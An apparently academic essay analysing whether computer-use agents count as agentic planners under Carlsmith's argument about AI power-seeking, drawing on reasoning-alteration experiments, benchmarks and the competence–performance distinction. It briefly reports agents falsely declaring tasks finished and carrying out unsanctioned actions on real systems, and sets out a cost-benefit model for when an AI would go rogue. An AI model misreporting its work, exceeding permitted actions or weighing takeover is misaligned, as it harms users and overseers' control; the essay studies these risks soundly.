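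*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a similar effect on 400 choices between two actions in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action, the original model chose that action 81.75% of the time, and the trained model 28.25%. Removing the reasoning lowered the trained model's accuracy from 86.5% to 80.75%, so it would have made most of its correct choices without writing anything. However, an agent that ignores altered reasoning may simply have noticed the mistake, which is desirable.

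Results for robots are mixed. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a model that controls a robot using images and written instructions. Swapping the objects named in the model's reasoning, while leaving the instruction intact, lowered its success rate from 97.3% to 76.5%. The researchers inspected five of these runs. Two had failed, and in both the robot acted on the object named in the altered text. But the robot still succeeded in most runs, so it did not rely on the reasoning alone.

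In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), by contrast, the meaning of the reasoning made no detectable difference to another robot model's success. The model completed 89% of tasks with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. Its gripper commands still differed from the original in 22.2% of cases with gibberish, within the range of 18.6% to 26.7% for the edited versions. A change in the action is therefore evidence that a plan guides it only if the action changes in the way the new text implies.

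Plans supplied by people also affect what agents achieve. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of programming agents with eight variations of a plan. Agents performed worse with a poor plan than with no plan, which suggests that they did not ignore their instructions. Without a plan, they fell back on routines from training that were often incomplete. Adding relevant steps early in the plan could also make results worse, particularly when those steps did not fit the model's usual approach. However, these plans were part of the instructions, so the results do not show whether agents follow plans they write themselves.

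None of these experiments altered the reasoning of an agent that works from desktop screenshots, but the method in *Project Ariadne* (2026) could be adapted to do so. It replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory step and reruns the agent from that point. In the screen-dimming task described earlier, researchers could replace a sentence about opening the Power panel with one about opening the Displays panel, without changing the screenshot. If the agent then opened Displays, but didn't when the replacement was gibberish, the sentence probably guided the click. If it opened Power anyway, they would still need to find out whether it had ignored the sentence or recognised it as a mistake.

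## Whether poor execution rules out agentic planning

By Carlsmith's definition, an agentic planner makes and executes plans. Computer-use agents often write sensible plans and then fail to complete the task, which suggests a simple argument that they are not agentic planners:

1. A system engages in agentic planning only if it executes its plans.
2. On long tasks, computer-use agents usually fail to execute their plans.
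3. On long tasks, therefore, they do not engage in agentic planning.

If this argument is right, the case for expecting agentic planners to seek power does not apply to these agents, at least on long tasks. The first step follows from the definition. The second is hard to dispute if executing a plan means finishing the task, since Claude Opus 4.8 completed only about a fifth of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows.

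But the same model finished 83.5% of the much shorter tasks in the revised OSWorld. If "execute" means "finish", the model usually counts as an agentic planner on two-minute tasks but not on tasks that take an hour and a half. People would sometimes fail this condition too. They completed about 72% of the original OSWorld tasks and 60% of the hardest tasks in *OS-MAP*, yet Carlsmith's standard example of agentic planning is a person planning and taking a trip. A required success rate high enough to exclude Opus 4.8 on short tasks would probably exclude people as well.

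### Two meanings of "execute"

Executing a plan can mean choosing outputs based on it, or achieving the intended effect with those outputs. Suppose an agent decides to archive an email, clicks where it takes the Archive button to be, and misses by five pixels. The agent chose the click based on its plan, but the email is still in the inbox. The argument above works only if executing a plan requires achieving the intended effect.

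Most of Carlsmith's text fits the other meaning. He excludes a language model that writes a business plan on request, because it does not write the plan "in order to select outputs/actions/policies that promote its objectives". The plan has no link to the model's own choices, and that excludes the model whether or not the business would make money.

He also does not assume that an agentic planner needs any particular set of opportunities for action, so a system that can only answer questions, with no mouse at all, may qualify. Clumsy use of a mouse should therefore not disqualify a system either. A system can also plan in order to take a single action. An agent that weighs the likely effects of one click before choosing it would therefore qualify for that click, even if it could not organise an hour's work.

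Carlsmith describes planners as selecting actions that "lead to outcomes that rate highly" by their own criteria. It makes more sense to read this phrase as describing the outcomes a planner expects. Read literally, it would exclude an agent whose click misses, but it would also mean that a traveller whose flight is cancelled had never planned the trip.

Carlsmith also says that an agentic planner need not plan in all circumstances. His example is a person pulling a hand away from a hot stove. An agent might likewise choose most of its clicks by habit and plan only when something unusual happens. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim that an agent plans hard to refute, because a defender can say of each failure that the agent was not planning at that moment. Carlsmith accepts that it may not be easy to tell whether a given system is planning.

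His "close enough" standard provides a partial test, which is whether a system resembles a planner closely enough to justify the predictions we would make about one. When we predict what people will do, we separate their objectives from their beliefs and their abilities. If a woman wants to catch the nine o'clock train and believes it leaves from platform 4, we expect her to try to get to platform 4. That prediction is still good if she is wrong about the platform or trips on the stairs. In the same way, a missed click does not refute the prediction that the agent would try to archive the email.

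Some failures do undermine predictions based on an agent's objective. Suppose an agent wants to stop the screen from dimming, but the Power panel won't open. If the agent is planning, it should look for another way to the setting, such as the search box. If it clicks "Power" another 20 times, the rule "repeat the last action" predicts its behaviour better than any objective does. In practice, Agent S2 found the dimming option under a different name, while repeated actions with no effect were the most common fault in Dong and colleagues' sample of real failures. Those repetitions are better evidence against planning than an occasional missed click, although a few repeats are sensible if the page might be slow.

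Success still matters as evidence. Carlsmith excludes robots that twitch randomly, and an agent whose actions hardly ever brought it closer to its goal would give us little reason to think it had chosen them by planning. But success does not settle whether an agent plans, either. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, carries out complex and flexible strategies over long periods, but Carlsmith leaves open whether it does anything close enough to choosing actions for their long-term consequences.

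### How Carlsmith later divided the condition

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a post from 2024, Carlsmith replaces the single condition with several. Three of them concern planning and execution:

- **Agentic planning capability:** the system can search over plans, choose between them by some criteria, and execute them.
- **Planning-driven behaviour:** in the case at hand, a process of this kind actually drives what the system does.
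- **Adequate execution coherence:** the system's later behaviour is consistent enough that the plan it chooses now gets executed.

A fourth condition is that the search includes plans for taking over, which the system can consider only if it understands how it might gain power.

The language model that writes business plans may be capable of planning, but it doesn't choose its words by predicting their effects and comparing them with the effects of alternatives. It therefore doesn't meet the condition that planning drives its behaviour. The experiments that altered agents' written reasoning are relevant to this condition because they test whether that reasoning affects what the agents do.

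The phrase "in the case at hand" also changes what counts as evidence. The question becomes whether planning drives the particular behaviour that might be dangerous, rather than whether the model is an agentic planner in general. An agent that fills in spreadsheets by habit could still plan carefully elsewhere, and one that plans its spreadsheet work well might not plan at all in a situation where it could gain power.

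Carlsmith's examples of agents failing the execution coherence condition have nothing to do with skill. In one, an AI chooses a plan and later pursues a contradictory priority that makes the plan fail. In another, a person resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. Someone who goes every day but can't lift the weights has kept the resolution, and an agent that keeps aiming for the right button and missing is in much the same position.

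It is less clear whether an agent that forgets its plan can meet the condition. Under the 2024 wording, the plan has to be executed, and an agent that forgets half of its plan has not executed it. Carlsmith's February 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, adds that the system must not abandon or undermine the plan by "pursuing alternative priorities". An agent that forgets a €400 limit has not adopted a different priority, so it seems to meet the condition under the new wording. However, the condition is there because a plan to gain power has to last long enough for the system to carry it out, and forgetting the plan would end it just as surely as a change of mind. This favours the broader reading, in which forgetting the plan also fails the condition.

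Most other changes to these conditions in the 2025 essay are in wording. For instance, "takeover" becomes the wider category of "going rogue", which means seeking power in unintended and problematic ways.

Carlsmith's view of existing systems changed more. In 2021, he thought the AI systems of the time lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness, or both. In the 2025 essay, he says that existing agents satisfy all three of the conditions above "at least in weak forms". The claim is in a short note that cites no experiments, so it is better read as an informed opinion than as a finding. When he wrote the essay, the best computer-use agents still failed more than half of OSWorld's short tasks. Carlsmith evidently did not think a low success rate disqualified them.

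### Competence and performance

On a more generous view, computer-use agents plan competently but control the interface poorly. A person using a computer in thick gloves, with the screen behind frosted glass, would also misread menus and miss buttons, but those mistakes would not show that the person could not plan.

This defence draws on Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, and performance, what someone does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" although they know the past tense of "swim", whereas people who speak only English fail to understand Mandarin because they lack the knowledge itself.

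Almost any failure can be blamed on some obstacle, so the distinction needs a test. Firestone describes two cases that provide one. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they did not know that things fall. But they also have poor control of their hands, so psychologists tested them without requiring them to grasp anything. In a puppet show, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them. They showed that they knew things fall once the test no longer depended on hand control.

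The other case is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore had a human family raise Nim and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Since he failed even when he didn't need to speak, it is safer to conclude that he lacked the ability.

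Firestone gives a similar example with machines. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to classify relations between shapes. The networks could learn to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Low visual acuity could not explain this failure. A restricted choice of answers could not explain it either, since the networks and people had the same two options.

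Removing an obstacle from a test is informative only if the obstacle is incidental to the ability in question. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call an obstacle an auxiliary task demand if it worsens performance and is conceptually independent of the ability the test is meant to measure. In one of their examples, researchers test grammar by asking a language model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by measuring which one the model assigns a higher probability. Comparing probabilities often gives better results. Commenting on grammar is a separate skill from following it, so the question adds a demand that can hide the model's grammatical ability.

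*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that the obstacle must also explain the failure better than a lack of ability would. Its example is a language model that makes mistakes about the letters in "strawberry". The model receives the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters, so the mistake is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning.

Some failures of computer-use agents meet these requirements and so provide very little evidence about whether the agent can plan. A tiny icon in a shrunken screenshot is hard to see, but seeing it has little to do with planning, and zooming in removes much of the difficulty. Delay is another incidental obstacle, since Chen and Wang's agent hit the moving balloon once software updated the position of its click.

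The defence is weaker for whole tasks. When a person did the clicking for GPT-4V, about half of its web tasks still failed. These failures do not prove that GPT-4V couldn't plan, because other obstacles may have remained. Researchers would have to remove those one at a time to find out. In *OS-MAP*, a specialist grounding model greatly improved GPT-4o's results on predictable tasks but barely helped when the task included surprises or several applications. Dealing with surprises and coordinating applications are important parts of planning.

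The help must also not supply the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who cannot solve a maths problem mentally but succeeds at once with pen and paper, which shows that the student already had the ability. A tutor who suggested the method would spoil the test, and a person who clicks for an agent may act a little like a tutor by interpreting vague instructions sensibly. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith does not count a system as an AI agent if people make up significant parts of it. So although GPT-4V's results with a human helper are evidence about its ability to plan, they don't show that a working AI agent met his conditions.

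Some researchers reject the distinction for language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Roni Katzir's view that when these models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". The paper disagrees, because a model's probabilities can contain information that the model does not use when answering a question.

Katzir's objection is weak when something outside the model causes the failure, such as software shrinking the image or the screen changing before the click arrives. It is more persuasive when a single model names the right button, has a clear view of it, and still gives the wrong coordinates. The same network produced both answers, so the error can't be attributed to a separate component that carries out the plan. Even then, the fault could be in how the network locates things on a screen, which is a different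 ability from planning.

### Is keeping track part of planning?

A more serious problem for the defence is that planning on a real computer involves more than listing steps. An agent also has to choose available means, watch for changes, and revise the plan when something goes wrong. If these activities are part of planning, an agent that loses track of its task has planned badly, and poor control of the interface does not excuse its failure.

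Carlsmith's illustration of agency supports this view. Someone who wants to travel to New York buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves, and gets up early to pack. Double-checking is as much a part of the planner's work as buying the ticket. A traveller who heard that the flight had moved to the evening but still went to the airport at dawn would have made a planning mistake, even if the original itinerary was good.

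This part of planning is easy to overlook because some of the clearest examples of artificial planners don't need it. AlphaGo always has the whole board in its input, and the board changes only through legal moves, so it doesn't have to remember where it put a stone or check whether a move took effect. On a desktop, much of the relevant state is hidden, and other people can change it. In the purchase-order task, for example, an agent that followed its original plan flawlessly would have produced the wrong form.

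Lost state therefore often fails Millière and Rathkopf's second requirement. Memory may be separate from planning when a person recites a list of numbers, but the agent cannot plan its next step in the form without knowing which purchases the new limit affects.

Losing track can make an agent a worse planner, but the objection doesn't show that the agent isn't planning. The definition of agentic planning requires plans based on models of the world, but doesn't require those models to be accurate. Carlsmith asks for reasonable accuracy only under strategic awareness, where the agent's model of the world has to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power. An agent that carefully applies an outdated $1,000 limit to every row is planning from a false belief, as people often do.

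Carlsmith also treats planning as a matter of degree. A system's planning can resemble human planning more or less closely, depending partly on how sophisticated and flexible its models and plans are. On this view, an agent that revises its plan after a pop-up but misses a change announced in a chat message is still a planner, though a limited one.

People forget things too, and they use lists, calendars and reminders to compensate. Firestone points out that listeners lose track of long, convoluted sentences because their working memory is limited, even though they know the grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to overlook such errors in people while counting them against models. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of comparing other minds with an inflated picture of human ability. An agent that needs a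 written checklist to finish a three-hour task is not obviously a worse planner than an accountant who needs one.

Under Carlsmith's conditions, depending on such a checklist does not disqualify an agent from being a planner. He allows an agentic planner to consist of many interacting parts that are not planners themselves, and the 2025 essay applies the argument to a modular agent as a whole. If a harness stores the requirements and returns them to the model at the right moment, the test is whether the combined system plans. A model could then fail the condition by itself but meet it as part of a larger agent, which is how people will mostly use it.

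The comparison with people has limits. Forgetful people usually know that they forget, so they write things down and check their notes later, but many of the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* kept no such record. Human fallibility does show that occasional forgetting is compatible with agentic planning, but it cannot explain why people completed most of the hardest *OS-MAP* tasks while the best single model of July 2025 completed none.

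How much a lost fact counts against planning also depends on whether the agent could have recovered it. If the harness deleted the manager's message, the loss counts little against the agent's planning. If the chat was still one click away, it counts more, because a planner that knew its memory was unreliable would have looked.

### What each kind of failure counts against

The failures described so far are relevant to different parts of Carlsmith's argument. In the table, "planning" covers both the ability to plan and whether a plan drives the behaviour, and "coherence" means execution coherence. "Advanced capability" is the separate requirement that a system outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power.

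| Failure | Planning | Coherence | Advanced capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed click | No | No | Yes, for work that needs the screen |
| Click based on an outdated screenshot | Only if the agent had reason to expect the change | No | Yes, for work where timing matters |
| Unknown menu | Weakly, since the agent's model of the program is poor | No | Yes, for work in that program |
| Lost constraint | Yes, if the agent had the information or could easily have checked it | Yes on the broad reading, no on the narrow one | Yes |
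| Unrepaired error | Yes, if the agent could see that something was wrong | Only if the agent drops the goal | Yes |
| Action against stated reasoning | Yes, if no other plan explains the action | Yes, if a competing priority took over | Yes, if the action was wrong |

Almost every entry in the last column is "yes", because any failure that makes an agent fail a task is evidence that it does not outperform the best humans at that task. Poor execution is therefore much better evidence against advanced capability than against agentic planning. Carlsmith separates these two conditions, but the argument at the start of this section conflates them by treating failure at a task as a failure to plan.

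Even for advanced capability, the evidence covers only certain kinds of work. A system needs to excel only at some set of tasks that confer power, and Carlsmith's examples include hacking and scientific research. An agent can do much of that work through commands and code, without having to click small icons. In 2026, agents using commands carried out long sequences of unsanctioned actions on real systems, as their developers acknowledged.

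The unknown menu is a borderline case. In the GIMP run, not knowing the menu counts very little against GPT-4V, since a person new to the program would not know it either. Failing to learn from each wrong dialog counts more, because a planner should improve its model of the program as it gets evidence. The table lists an unknown menu and an unrepaired error separately, but this run contained both.

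Errors caused by an outdated screenshot can also reflect delay alone or delay combined with poor planning. No agent could have foreseen a banner that appeared without warning and pushed a button down the page. In the hotel task, however, the agent had seen enough of the drifting advertisement to expect it to move again, so continuing to click where it had just been was a planning mistake as well as a problem of delay.

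Actions that contradict an agent's reasoning are the hardest to classify. When o4-mini set file permissions that it had just called insecure, it evidently was not acting on a plan to protect the files. But it may have been following a plan to do what the user said, in which case its remark about security was a comment on the request. Researchers would have to rule out other plans that could have led to the same action before counting such a case against planning.

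Gemma 2's failure to act on its own calculations in the button game is harder to attribute to other causes, because the model had no interface to operate and no user had asked it to do anything else. However, the model was fairly small and the game was simple, and in the file-locking experiment a different agent's written reasoning strongly influenced its own actions.

### Why the premise does not depend on current agents

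Carlsmith's premise concerns what people will be able to build by 2070, so it could be true even if every current computer-use agent failed the planning condition. In 2021, he put its probability at about 65%, when he thought existing systems did not meet all three of its conditions. His estimate is therefore consistent with agents in 2026 still failing some of them.

Current failures could still be informative if they revealed a lasting obstacle. Carlsmith notes that the sooner the relevant systems arrive, the more we can learn about them from present-day systems. Missed clicks do not look like a lasting obstacle, because grounding has improved quickly since 2024. Losing track of long tasks might be a better candidate, because agents still complete few of the longest workflows. But external records and independent checks have already helped with some of those tasks, and four decades is a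 long time for a problem that engineers are working on.

In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith argues that developers are trying to build planning, planning-driven behaviour and coherence, among other things, because customers want agents that can complete a week-long coding project or run a company. An agent that forgets its instructions after an hour is a poor product. In 2021, he also wrote that developers might do without agentic planning, because many tasks don't seem to need it and specialised systems may have less use for it. An agent that reliably followed step-by-step procedures written by people could succeed at office work without becoming a much better planner.

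Poor execution may affect the risk in another way, by making it less worthwhile for an agent to seek power. The 2025 essay compares an AI's best option for going rogue with its best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and she would have to live on the run afterwards. A simplified calculation of what the attempt is worth to her is:

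value of trying = p × G − (1 − p) × L

Here p is her chance of success, G is how much she values succeeding after allowing for what it would take, and L is how bad it would be to fail. Suppose G and L are both 10, and keeping her job is worth 2. With a 50% chance of success, trying is worth 0, so she keeps her job. If she were a better hacker and her chance rose to 80%, trying would be worth 6, and by this calculation she would steal the money. She plans equally well in both cases, and only her ability to carry out the plan has changed.

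An agent that executes plans badly may have a similar reason not to try anything ambitious. This gives some protection, but only while the agent is unlikely to succeed and knows it. Computer-use agents often declare a task finished when it isn't, so they may judge their own chances poorly. An agent that overestimated its abilities could attempt a plan that was bound to fail and do damage along the way.

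The premise also requires strategic awareness, so better execution alone would not satisfy it. Carlsmith has in mind a system that could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and that would use this knowledge when it plans. An agent can file an expense claim perfectly without this knowledge, so passing or failing a desktop benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether it has strategic awareness.
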